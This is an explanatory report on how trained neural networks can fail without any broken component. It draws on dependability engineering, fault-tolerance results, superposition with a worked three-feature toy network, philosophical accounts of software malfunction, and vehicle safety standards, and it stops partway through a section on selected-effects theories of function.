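# Defining malfunction in neural networks whose failures have no localisable faulty component

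## How a network can fail without a broken part

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. Its basic units, called neurons, all work in much the same way. A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous one as its input. The largest networks have many billions of weights.

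A training procedure sets those weights. It starts from random values, runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process, often millions of times. Engineers choose the examples, the loss and the arrangement of layers, but they don't set the weights by hand.

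A trained network can fail even though nothing in it has broken. For example, an image classifier might recognise dogs and bicycles separately but miss both when a dog stands in front of a bicycle. An engineer could inspect it and find no corrupted memory or dead neurons, with every unit computing exactly the sum its weights prescribe. Calling this a malfunction is about as tempting as saying that the network works just as training left it.

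In this report, a network's standard is the specification, training history or user requirements that determine what it is supposed to do. These can disagree. A failure is an output or behaviour that departs from the standard, and a fault is the property of the network, its data or its training that causes a failure. A malfunctioning system does not do what its standard requires, but accounts differ on what else malfunction involves. A component is any part into which an analyst divides the network, from a single weight up to a layer. A distributed failure depends on many components together, none of which is at fault by itself.

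### From fault to failure

Engineers already have a general account of how systems fail, from the study of when people can justifiably trust a machine's service, known as dependability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain from fault to incorrect state to failure. A fault produces an incorrect state somewhere inside the system, and one wrong value may cause others. If the incorrect state reaches the boundary where users receive the service, the service deviates from what is correct, and that event is the failure.

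A memory cell that always holds 0 has a fault, but the fault lies dormant as long as the program stores only 0s there. When the program stores a 1, the cell still holds 0, so the system's internal state is incorrect. This has no further effect if the program overwrites the cell before reading it. But if the program adds the value to a bank balance and prints the result, the customer sees a wrong balance, which is a failure.

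Avižienis and colleagues use "error" for the incorrect state, whereas in machine learning an error is usually a wrong answer. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that fault, error and failure have no consistent meaning across standards, and then adopts the ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 definitions, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error. This reverses the order used by Avižienis and colleagues, in which a fault causes an error.

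The chain is useful for diagnosis because it repeats at every scale. On this account, a component is itself a system with its own components, down to whatever level the analyst treats as indivisible. When a component fails to deliver its service, its failure counts as a fault in the system that contains it. An investigator can therefore start from the crashed aircraft or the wrong balance, find the component that failed, and then search inside that component in the same way.

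Tracing a failure back to a faulty component requires knowing what each component should have done. A pressure sensor has a data sheet and a subroutine has a description of what it returns, but a weight of 0.37 in a trained network has no such specification. No one chose that value or decided what it should contribute to the output. Training adjusted all the weights together, and a second run from another random start would have produced a different value. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) notes that ordinary software expresses its logic as control flow, while a deep-learning program relies on the weights between neurons. An engineer can check control flow line by line against its intended behaviour, but cannot check individual weights this way.

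The middle link, an incorrect internal state, is also hard to identify. We can call a state incorrect only if we know the correct one, and for a middle layer's activations there is usually no reference except what the trained weights produce. Someone can check the output by recognising that an image shows a dog, but that doesn't by itself establish what the activations should have been.

### Faulty parts and failing systems

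Whether a part is faulty and whether the system fails are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

| | The system meets its standard | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Some part is faulty** | A few neurons go silent and the output stays within tolerance | So many neurons go silent that the output leaves its tolerance |
| **No part is faulty** | Ordinary correct operation | Every unit computes what its weights prescribe and the output is still wrong |

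Engineers knew long before neural networks that a part can fail and still function, and that an undamaged artefact can perform inadequately. Del Frate (2014), in *Failure*, a philosophical study of the engineering concept, mentions an investigation of car seat belts in which the investigators described the push-buttons as failed yet still functioning. For the opposite case, he cites the Code of Hammurabi, which punishes a builder whose house collapses and, under a different law, makes a shipbuilder repair a boat that is not watertight. The collapse is damage to the house itself, whereas the lack of watertightness is inadequate performance, which can occur even in an artefact in pristine condition.

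Researchers have studied neural networks that work despite a faulty part for much longer than networks that fail without one, originally because they wanted to build networks in hardware that wears out. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) treat a network as a distributed system whose neurons fail independently. A crashed neuron sends nothing, which the next layer reads as zero. A Byzantine neuron, a term from distributed computing, sends an arbitrary value. They ask how many such failures a network can tolerate without retraining.

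A network can usually lose some neurons and still do its task, because most networks are over-provisioned, with more neurons than the minimum they need. Suppose the task requires outputs within ε of the true value and the intact network achieves a finer accuracy ε′, leaving slack of ε − ε′. In a network with a single layer of neurons, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, each crash removes at most w from the output, where w is the largest weight leading to it. The network therefore stays within ε after any set of up to (ε − ε′)/w crashes. If the required accuracy is 0.10, the achieved accuracy is 0.03 and the largest weight is 0.01, any seven neurons can crash without pushing the error past 0.10. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that this bound is tight, meaning that with more crashes, some choice of neurons and input pushes the error past ε.

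Byzantine neurons are worse because, if connections can carry values of any size, a single one in the last layer can ruin any network by sending a number large enough to swamp the rest. Capping the values that connections can carry restores some tolerance. The guarantee weakens with depth, since later layers can amplify a disturbance from an early one. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) objects that such worst-case bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers.

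Experiments have given mixed results on how well networks tolerate damage. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, review older studies in which networks lost units without performing worse, including one type that tolerated losses of up to 40 per cent. In other studies they review, tolerance depended on the training algorithm or even on the network's initial state. They also distinguish fault tolerance, where a system still performs to specification after parts fail, from graceful degradation, where its performance merely declines gradually. *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* (Piuri, 2001) reports simulations of layered networks in which even single errors noticeably affected the computation, and retraining around the damage reduced the effect but did not remove it. Neither result contradicts the theorem about crashes,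 which guarantees survival only where there is slack.

In all of this work, "faulty" means departing from what the trained network specifies. For El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, a neuron is correct when it executes its assigned computation, which is defined by the trained weights. A neuron that departs from those weights is faulty in the same way as a stuck memory cell. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examines how a safety standard for road vehicles applies to machine learning, argues that when a neuron randomly changes its connections in operation, the fault is a conventional one in the software that runs the network, not one specific to neural networks. This definition doesn't help with the classifier that misses the dog and the bicycle, because every neuron in it follows the trained weights, and the weights themselves are in question.

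### Many features in few dimensions

A search among the neurons may find no faulty part, partly because networks distribute information. Piuri compares this arrangement to a hologram because a disturbance in one neuron or weight slightly affects the whole computation but generally destroys no part of it completely. Conventional fault tolerance tries to confine a fault to the module where it arose, but a representation distributed over the whole network has no such modules.

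The activations of a layer with n neurons are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) work from the hypothesis that networks represent a feature, meaning some property of the input such as "contains fur", as a direction in this space. That direction need not coincide with a single neuron. If feature 1 is present with strength x₁ and feature 2 with strength x₂, the layer holds the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the two feature directions. A later layer recovers a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's direction.

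If all the feature directions are at right angles, measuring one feature picks up nothing from the others, but an n-dimensional layer then has room for only n features. In superposition, a layer stores more than n features, so their directions must overlap, and the presence of one feature looks like a slight presence or absence of another. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. The ReLU also helps by cutting off negative interference at zero.

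To test whether training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When there were five features in two dimensions and each was usually present, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were present less often, the networks represented more of them, and the directions for five equally important features that were rarely present formed a regular pentagon. The researchers say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

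*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a study that identified about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The study's researchers thought it likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of the full number. A network with more features than neurons must have polysemantic neurons, which each help represent several features. This complicates the search for a fault. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) names polysemanticity as one of the obstacles to reading a network's weights like a program, because what a neuron's activation contributes varies with the context.

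### A network with six weights

A failure with no faulty part is easiest to see where one can check every number. Elhage and colleagues' basic model computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The matrix W compresses the features x into a smaller space, its transpose Wᵀ reads them out again, and b is a constant offset. Drop the offset, and let there be three features A, B and C, each either absent (0) or present (1), in two dimensions. Their directions are arrows of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

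A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

These six numbers are the network's only weights. To read out a feature, the network takes the dot product of the stored point and that feature's arrow. For two arrows of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5 at 120 degrees. Suppose a feature counts as reported when its readout is at least 0.6, and the standard is that the network reports exactly the features that are present.

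With A alone, the readout for A is 1, and the ReLU raises the readouts for B and C from −0.5 to 0. With A and B together, the stored point is their sum, (0.5, 0.866). The readouts for A and B are then each 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is below the cut-off.

| Features present | Readout A | Readout B | Readout C | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Correct |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | Correct |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Misses both |
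| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | Misses all three |

By symmetry, the other single features behave like A, and the other pairs behave like A and B. So the network recognises each feature by itself but misses any two together, as the classifier did with the dog and the bicycle.

No other choice of directions for the arrows would work. Suppose the three arrows have length 1 and lie anywhere in the plane. When two features are present with an angle θ between their arrows, each has a readout of 1 + cos θ. For that readout to reach 0.6, cos θ must be at least −0.4, so θ must be at most 113.6 degrees for all three pairs.

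Suppose first that the arrows spread all the way round, so that no half-plane contains them. Then the three angles between neighbours add up to 360 degrees. But three angles of at most 113.6 degrees add up to less than 341, so at least one pair must fail.

If the arrows do fit within a half-plane, one of them lies between the other two. If the angles on either side of it are α and β, the outer arrows are α + β apart. When only the two outer features are present, each has a readout of 1 + cos(α + β), while the absent middle feature has a readout of cos α + cos β. The middle readout equals 2·cos((α + β)/2)·cos((α − β)/2). Since α − β is no larger in size than α + β, this product is at least 2·cos²((α + β)/2), which equals 1 + cos(α + β). The absent feature therefore scores at least as high as the two present ones, so any arrangement that detects the outer pair also falsely reports the middle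 feature.

Arrows at 0, 55 and 110 degrees give the right result for each feature on its own and for both neighbouring pairs, but not for the outer pair. When the outer two features are present, each has a readout of 0.66, while the absent feature between them has a readout of 1.15.

In three dimensions, the arrows could be set at right angles and every combination would come out correctly. The network fails because it lacks a dimension, not because any of its six weights is defective. Elhage and colleagues note that one can rotate the stored space of such a model without changing anything the model does. Turning the three arrows by 90 degrees gives all six weights new values but leaves every readout in the table the same. If the failure came from a weight wrongly set to 0.866, changing that value by rotation should have changed the readouts.

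The cut-off is more plausibly at fault than any weight. Setting it to 0.5 would let the triangle pass every pair, as would lengthening all the arrows by a tenth. But neither change helps when all three features are present. The arrows then cancel, and the stored point is the same as for an empty input, so no cut-off can distinguish the two inputs.

Training did not go wrong either, if it produced the triangle. Elhage and colleagues give the equilateral triangle as the optimal strategy for three equally important and equally sparse features. Suppose each feature is present in one input out of twenty, independently of the others, and the loss is the total squared difference between the features and their readouts. With the triangle, a pair has a loss of 0.5 and a triple has a loss of 3, but both are rare, so the average loss is about 0.004. Keeping A and B at right angles and dropping C gets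 the pair A and B right, but the average loss is 0.05, nearly thirteen times as much. Minimising the loss therefore favours the triangle, even though it gets every pair wrong.

Larger networks can handle more features, but only up to a limit. Adler and Shavit study networks that must compute with their features, for example by reporting for many pairs whether both members are present. Representing m features can take as few neurons as some multiple of log m, but computing m features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, whatever the architecture, even when only two inputs are active at a time. A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most roughly n²/log n features. The result covers a class of logical problems, and nobody has shown how close trained networks come to the limit. The limit applies to the layer as a whole, so inspecting the neurons one by one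 would not reveal it.

A dependability engineer could object that the chain from fault to failure still holds, because someone chose two dimensions for three features and that choice is the fault. The taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues does include faults that developers introduce deliberately but without malice, generally as trade-offs for performance or cost. They note that people often recognise these as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* likewise places the faults peculiar to machine learning in the network's topology, the learning algorithm or the training set. The objection is sound, and it identifies a cause of the failure without identifying a broken part in the network. But whether the designer made a mistake then depends on the standard the network is held to. If it only ever had to recognise one feature at a time, two dimensions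 were enough and a third would have been unnecessary.

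## Standards set by designers and users

The most familiar standard for an artefact is what people want it to do. A network's designers had a purpose in mind, which they may have written down as a specification, and its users have their own requirements. By either standard, the classifier that misses a dog in front of a bicycle seems to malfunction, since nobody wanted it to miss such dogs. But some philosophers of computing have argued that software built to a wrong design does not malfunction, and their argument applies to trained networks with little change.

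### Levels of abstraction

The argument starts from the fact that one can describe the same program in more or less detail. Each description, called a level of abstraction, includes some features of the system and leaves out the rest. *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) used such levels to classify the errors of ordinary software. *Bias and Miscomputation* (Manganini, 2025), a doctoral thesis, lists five levels. The table illustrates each with a program that computes factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24.

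| Level | What it describes | Factorial program |
|---|---|---|
| Functional specification | The intended output for each input | Return the factorial of a whole number |
| Design specification | The operations needed to achieve this | Repeated multiplication of whole numbers |
| Algorithm design | A step-by-step procedure | Return 1 for 0; otherwise multiply n by the factorial of n − 1 |
| Algorithm implementation | The program code | The same procedure written in the language C |
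| Algorithm execution | Physical events in the machine | Currents in the circuits |

Each level sets the standard for the one below it. The code is correct if it carries out the algorithm, and the algorithm is correct if it returns the outputs in the functional specification.

Fresco and Primiero distinguish four kinds of error. Mistakes are conceptual, as when a designer misunderstands what the client wants. Failures are material errors, such as an algorithm that implements a sound specification poorly, so they use the word for a cause of bad output and not for the bad output itself. Slips are errors of syntax or meaning in the code. Operational malfunctions are hardware breakdowns while the program runs, and only these match what philosophers usually mean by an artefact malfunctioning.

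### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, ask whether software can malfunction as a car or a camera can. They separate a type, such as a model of car, from its tokens, the individual cars. A token dysfunctions if it is less reliable or less effective at its function than people can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with missing teeth is unreliable because it sometimes fails to start the car, and a cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it leaves streaks. Each token is compared with others of its type, so a cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction as long as it hits as often as the others.

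An artefact misfunctions if it does its job but also has an unwanted side effect, like a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the user. Floridi and colleagues set three conditions for an individual artefact, or token: using it produces the side effect, the side effect gives people a reason not to use it, and normal tokens of the same type don't produce it. For a whole type, the third condition is instead that some comparable type with the same function can avoid the side effect. On this account, petrol cars do not misfunction by polluting as long as avoiding the pollution would take extraordinary effort.

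Floridi and colleagues describe a model of gas oven that cooked food properly but scorched the kitchen floor because it lacked an adequate heat shield. No part was faulty, since the manufacturer had never installed a shield. They conclude that the type misfunctions because of its poor design.

Floridi and colleagues treat safety as a constraint on how a camera does its job, separate from the job itself. One could instead define the camera's function as taking pictures without burning anyone, which would make overheating just another dysfunction, but they argue that nobody could ever finish listing the harms such a function would have to exclude.

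This reply works less well for networks that detect things, because a detector's function has to include leaving out absent features as well as reporting present ones. Of the earlier networks that store three features in two dimensions, the one with arrows 120 degrees apart reports neither A nor B when both are present, which resembles a dysfunction. The one with arrows at 0, 55 and 110 degrees reports both outer features when they are present, but also reports the absent middle one, which resembles a misfunction. If leaving out absent features were merely a constraint, a detector that reported all three features for every input would perform its function perfectly and only have side effects.

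### Why copies of a program cannot malfunction

Floridi and colleagues argue that no installed copy (token) of a piece of software can dysfunction, because all copies contain the same instructions and so none is less reliable than the rest. If one computer gives a wrong answer where others do not, the cause lies in its hardware, whereas a wrong answer from every copy is due to the design.

Suppose a programmer means to write x × y but writes x + y. For the inputs 3 and 4, the program returns 7 instead of 12. Floridi and colleagues hold that one should judge each copy of the program by the function its code actually specifies, which is x + y, so 7 is correct. In their view, the programmer made an error, but no copy malfunctions. They treat a faulty compiler, the program that translates code for the machine, the same way. Because the compiler is also software, they blame its designer.

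Floridi and colleagues reach the same result for side effects. In 2008 a patch for the online game EVE Online used a file called boot.ini, also the name of a file that the operating system needs to start, and thousands of computers then failed to start. On their account, no copy of the patch misfunctioned, because there was no normal copy to compare it with. A type of software can misfunction, but only in comparison with another type. If one word processor restarts whenever the user switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, and a comparable one does not, the first misfunctions as a type. Even then, they trace the trouble to errors in the design or specification.

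The network with arrows at 120 degrees fits this pattern. If a firm installs the network's six weights in 10,000 devices, every device fails to report A and B when they occur together, so no copy is worse than the others. One could also say that the network's function is to report a feature that occurs alone and otherwise report nothing. By that standard it is right on all eight possible inputs, but it performs the intended function correctly on only four.

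Floridi and colleagues do allow that if every camera of one model failed to take pictures, the model could be called dysfunctional compared with cameras in general, as well as badly designed. Likewise, the six-weight network is dysfunctional compared with feature detectors in general, since a detector with three dimensions would get every combination right.

Floridi and colleagues also assume that making another token means copying the first. Engineers can instead train ten networks with the same data, layers and loss, each from different random starting weights. If nine reach an accuracy of 92 per cent and the tenth reaches only 70, the tenth is less effective than one can justifiably expect from that design and training. It therefore meets the definition of dysfunction, even though its hardware is sound and the same design worked in the other nine. Floridi and colleagues allow that the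 line between type and token can fall elsewhere at another level of abstraction, so this case extends their account without contradicting it. But if all ten networks miss the dog and the bicycle, comparing them gives no grounds for complaint.

### Whether a wrong program computes wrongly

Fresco and Primiero count both design errors and hardware breakdowns as miscomputations, cases in which a system computes, but wrongly. In *Mechanistic miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2014) objected that an outside error, such as a programmer's, cannot make a physically sound machine miscompute. He relies on the mechanistic account of computation, which defines a computer as a mechanism that transforms strings of digits according to a rule. Such a mechanism has no access to what the programmer wanted, so if it carries out its program, it computes correctly and the mistake is the programmer's.

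Dewhurst's *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (2020) extended the objection to broken hardware. A logic gate might add two voltages, each 0 or 1, and switch on if the sum exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the gate switches on only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. If wear lowers the threshold to 0.5, one input is enough, and the gate computes OR. Dewhurst grants that the worn gate is a malfunctioning component. But he denies that it miscomputes, because its physical structure now embodies a new rule and its behaviour fits that rule exactly. On this view, a machine that catches fire doesn't miscompute either, because it has stopped computing.

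The same reasoning covers a neuron, which also adds up its inputs and responds to the sum. Whether training or damage gave the neuron its weights, it computes the function they determine. On this view no network could compute wrongly, however badly it served its users. A standard that every physical structure meets cannot separate good networks from bad ones, so Dewhurst's argument gives a reason to look for the standard outside the computation. He would still let people talk of miscomputation, as long as they don't take it for a distinct kind of malfunction.

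De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, offer another reply to the argument that software cannot malfunction because only hardware or design can be to blame. They say the argument rests on two assumptions, and they reject both. "Complete control" is the assumption that engineers determine everything a machine does through the software they write, and "self-containedness" is the assumption that this software is a single closed unit. Software has become too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault in it, and many people and processes take part in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error. In a short summary of the paper, also titled *Can’t software malfunction?*, de Haas (2025) adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who could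 have anticipated it.

For example, an update to an image library might slightly change how a program shrinks photographs before passing them to a classifier, and the classifier's accuracy might drop even though its weights and hardware are unchanged. A defender of Floridi and colleagues could blame the library, as they blamed the compiler, but the library may meet its own specification and work well for every other program.

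Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, agree that the two presuppositions no longer hold but doubt that dropping them is enough. They object that, in the EVE Online case, de Haas and Houkes end up blaming the Windows engineers for not preventing the file deletion, which only shifts responsibility to other engineers.

### Errors in learned systems

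Complete control is even less plausible for a trained network, because its engineers never chose the weights. Buda and colleagues argue that a learned model has no functional specification of its own. Its behaviour results from running a training procedure on data, so there is no prior specification to compare it with. They therefore judge a larger unit, the machine-learning system, which consists of the training sample, the training engine (the program that does the training) and the learned model.

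An error of design is any error in the sample or the engine. It may be an inconsistency, such as a loss that doesn't suit the output layer. Binary cross-entropy, for example, takes a probability p and equals −log p when the right answer is yes and −log(1 − p) when it is no. If the output layer uses the ReLU, p can be 0 or 3, but log 0 and log(1 − 3) are undefined. An error of design may also be an omission, as when nobody sets how many examples the engine processes at once and it uses an unsuitable default. Data can also be inconsistent or incomplete.

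An error of prediction is a mismatch between the model's label and the true one, as when a face recogniser labels a man with feminine features as a woman. Buda and colleagues regard some of these errors as inevitable. An error of justification is a right answer reached for the wrong reasons. Their example is a classifier trained to tell wolves from dogs. Many of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, and analysis showed that the classifier was relying on the background colour. Such an error can occur even when every test answer is correct, so a standard based only on correct outputs would miss it.

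These categories show how something can be wrong with a system although no weight is defective, but they don't always identify what is wrong. When the six-weight network misses A and B together, it makes an error of prediction. The obvious explanation is the choice of two dimensions, which is neither inconsistent with the other settings nor an omission. The sample isn't defective either, if the features really do occur together as rarely as they do in it. Buda and colleagues also describe design errors more broadly, as mismatches between the function the designer intended and the one the system implements. That description covers the missed pairs only if the designer intended the network to detect pairs.

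### Users and reference distributions

Classifying failures as errors of design, prediction or justification describes a system at one moment and assigns most of the responsibility to the people who built it. Buda and colleagues add an account based on user levels, which cover designers, programmers, owners, policymakers and end users. For a learned system, they also include levels for the training sample, the training engine and the model. On this account, the specification combines the requirements of people at all the levels, rather than being imposed from the top, and it changes as they find new uses.

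In 2000, two people used software in ways its designers had not foreseen. Tatsuo Horiuchi, a Japanese retiree, began to paint with the drawing tools in Excel, and Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, wrote the ILOVEYOU virus with macros, small programs that run inside other software. The specifications neither included nor excluded either use. Later versions improved the drawing tools and stopped downloaded macros from running by default. Buda and colleagues say that a pragmatic miscomputation occurs when a system allows an unforeseen use that its specification explicitly forbids. This definition distinguishes the virus from the paintings, but it also seems to imply that the virus's first victims suffered no miscomputation, because no specification yet forbade what it did.

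Under one proposal for learned systems, a miscomputation occurs when the distance between the distribution of outputs and a reference distribution exceeds some threshold. Suppose that 20 per cent of faces with a certain mix of features belong to men, but the share is 8 per cent in the training sample, and the learned model labels only 2 per cent of such faces as men. If the distance is the difference between the shares, the model is 6 percentage points from the sample and 18 from the world. With a threshold of 10 points, this counts as a miscomputation if the reference is the world, but not if it is the sample.

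In this example, the distance from the world grows by 12 points when someone collects the sample and by another 6 in training. Buda and colleagues call such a sequence a miscomputation chain. It runs from the world through the sample, the engine and the model to the end user. The distance can increase at every link, but it can also shrink. If the engineers gave the men in the sample more weight and the model then labelled 17 per cent of the faces as men, its output would be only 3 points from the world. The chain may also start from an ideal distribution if the designers don't want to reproduce the world.

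A chain can thus link a failure to a stage of development even when no part of the network is faulty. But it does not determine which reference to judge the network against, and whether the face recogniser counts as malfunctioning depends on that reference. Buda and colleagues accept this and distinguish two kinds of miscomputation, each with its own kind of reference. An implementation miscomputation occurs when the system badly approximates what its designers intended, and an instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with what the end user asked for.

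Buda and colleagues illustrate both with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, a program that makes pictures from written requests. Requests for a person holding a spoon or a fork produced realistic people. A request for a person holding a knife produced cartoon figures, including a tomato, and none of them had a knife. Adding "in the kitchen" to the request produced realistic people with knives. The researchers report comparable results in 64 tests over nine months. They attribute the cartoons to automatic measures against violent or racially biased images, although their evidence for this is the pictures. If they are right, the measures worked as the designers wanted, but the user still didn't get a picture of a knife.

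### Whether intentions can fix a function

All of these accounts assume that the designers' intentions are settled. Manganini challenges that assumption with an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who claims that by "plus" they meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Every sum they had done before fits both functions. Kripke considers several facts about the person that might settle which function they meant, such as a mental image or a disposition to answer in a certain way, and rejects them all.

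Manganini carries this over to computers by distinguishing two kinds of intention. Her example is a specification for two traffic lights, requiring at least one to show red at all times. The designer has a teleological intention, that traffic should cross the junction safely, and a semantic intention, to mean something by the symbols in the specification. Nothing in the written symbol "Red" makes it stand for red and not green. If only the designer's semantic intention could settle this, and Kripke is right that no fact constitutes such an intention, then nothing settles which function the system implements. More evidence about the machine wouldn't help, because a machine produces only finitely many outputs and any unexpected output might be a breakdown.

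Manganini's argument depends on Kripke's premise, which she doesn't defend, so a reader who thinks that people can mean addition by "plus" can reject her conclusion. Designers' intentions can also leave a function open simply because the designers never considered some cases. Suppose the makers of the six-weight network specified that it should "report the feature in the input" and only discussed inputs with one feature. Their specification and examples fit both a network that reports every feature present and one that reports a feature only when it appears alone. If asked now, they can decide that the network should report both features in a pair, but this sets a new standard and doesn't reveal what the old one required.

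Some accounts require more than an intention. Houkes and Vermaas tie an artefact's function to a use plan, a series of actions through which people use it to reach a goal, and they require good reasons to believe that the artefact can play its part. Manganini discusses Hurshman's objection that designers of learned systems often lack such reasons because they don't know how the systems work. Tests can justify some confidence, but Hurshman considers it fragile when the system moves to a new setting. Manganini answers that not every learned system is opaque, but large neural networks usually are, so the objection still applies to them. In a 2026 paper listed on PhilPeople, De Haas defends the view that designers' intentions fix the functions of software.

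Manganini adopts the user-level account that Buda and Primiero had proposed. It judges an artefact by agreement among its users, much as Kripke grounds talk of meaning in agreement among a community of speakers. On this account, a system is correct if the different ways people use it, and want to use it, converge in the specification. Suppose a small hardware fault keeps one traffic light red for a few extra seconds, so that both lights are briefly red. Pedestrians start to cross in that interval and come to rely on it. The delay is then what the lights should do for the pedestrians, although it is a glitch for the designers, who planned only for vehicles.

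As long as the two groups disagree, their uses do not converge, so the definition of correctness is not met. Manganini nevertheless concludes that the system works correctly on this account, because the specification requires at least one red light and two red lights satisfy it. This verdict rests on the written specification rather than on agreement among users. A possible defence is that designers and pedestrians agree on what "red" means even though they disagree on what the lights are for. But the verdict then depends on how much the specification includes. In Manganini's own description, the light stays red longer than specified, so the same lights are malfunctioning if timing counts as part of the standard.

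Manganini notes that a learned model has no functional specification that its designers could edit to allow or forbid a behaviour. In her view, whether the mislabelled face counts as an error depends on the intentions of the people involved. Someone who wants the recogniser to treat everyone fairly at a workplace entrance will call the label an error, while someone who asked only for good average performance on typical faces may not. Requirements that users share can serve as a standard, but when users disagree, someone must decide whose requirements count and write them down.

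### Faults and insufficiencies in engineering

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour of a system with respect to its design intent. The definition covers both random hardware failures and systematic ones, which come from errors in design or manufacture and recur until someone changes the design or the process. A programmer who writes x + y instead of x × y can therefore cause malfunctioning behaviour under ISO 26262, but Floridi and colleagues would call this only a design error.

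A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It calls their source functional insufficiency, which can lie in the specification or the performance. For example, a car's specification is insufficient if its makers never considered a dog in front of a bicycle. If they required the car to detect the dog but its classifier cannot do so in that scene, the problem is insufficient performance.

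The boundary between the two standards is hard to draw for a trained classifier, because failing to recognise a dog can count both as behaviour against the design intent and as a performance limit. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It builds on both standards and covers a learned system's insufficient outputs as well as its hardware and design faults.

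Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen without any component failing. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Most likely, its legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, and the software registered this as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the signal would affect the software.

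Investigators could clear each of the lander's parts by checking it against its requirements, but they cannot do this for a neuron, because it has no requirements of its own. Leveson's remedy applies more easily to networks, because she asks engineers to state safety constraints for the whole system and design it to meet them. For the classifier, one such constraint might be to detect any animal within 30 metres, whatever the background. A classifier that misses the dog violates this constraint whether or not anyone can find a part responsible.

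## Standards set by training history, causal role and normal performance

A heart has no designer and no written requirements, yet doctors can tell when one is malfunctioning. Philosophers have tried to explain this by basing a standard on facts about organisms: the history that produced their organs, what each organ contributes to the whole, or how well the organs of similar organisms work. Comparable facts are available for neural networks. Training produces their weights, the weights jointly produce behaviour, and engineers can train more networks for comparison.

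### Functions from selection

The selected-effects theory, developed by the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, says that a trait's function is whatever natural selection, or a similar process, recently favoured it for doing. Garson, a philosopher of biology who defends a broader version, uses the example of zebra stripes. The leading hypothesis is that biting flies avoid landing on them. If striped zebras left more offspring for that reason, the function of the stripes is to deter flies. A heart pumps blood and also makes a beating sound, but the sound is a side effect because selection did not favour hearts for making it.

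Neander, whom Floridi and colleagues quote, holds that a part malfunctions when it cannot do what it was selected for. Its history determines what it is supposed to do, so a heart that has stopped beating is still supposed to pump even though it no longer can. A part can also fail without malfunctioning, as when a healthy lung supplies no oxygen under water. The thing that malfunctions is whatever selection acted on, which in an organism is usually a part.

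The traditional theory gives functions only to things that reproduce or are copied, which excludes a network's weights. Garson drops this restriction. Neurons do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. Similarly, an infant that gets its father's attention with a piercing cry may keep that cry and abandon the rest. In Garson's generalised theory, a function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or retention in a population.

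Critics of Garson's account objected that soft rocks on a beach erode sooner than hard ones, so hardness seems to acquire the function of resisting erosion. Yet nobody thinks that an eroding rock malfunctions. Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population because they do not affect one another's chances of lasting, but rocks in a tumbler do. He now requires that members of a population be of the same type and affect one another's prospects by using common resources, as animals do at a water hole. This excludes rocks in a tumbler, which grind each other down without using a shared resource.

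### Whether gradient descent selects

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly adjusts a single network that neither reproduces nor competes with others. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that this is still selection. On his account, selection requires random variation, states that last for different lengths of time, and enough continuity between states for improvements to build up. His model is a single combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who spins every wheel once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase. Someone who keeps each correct letter and spins the rest should need about ten minutes.

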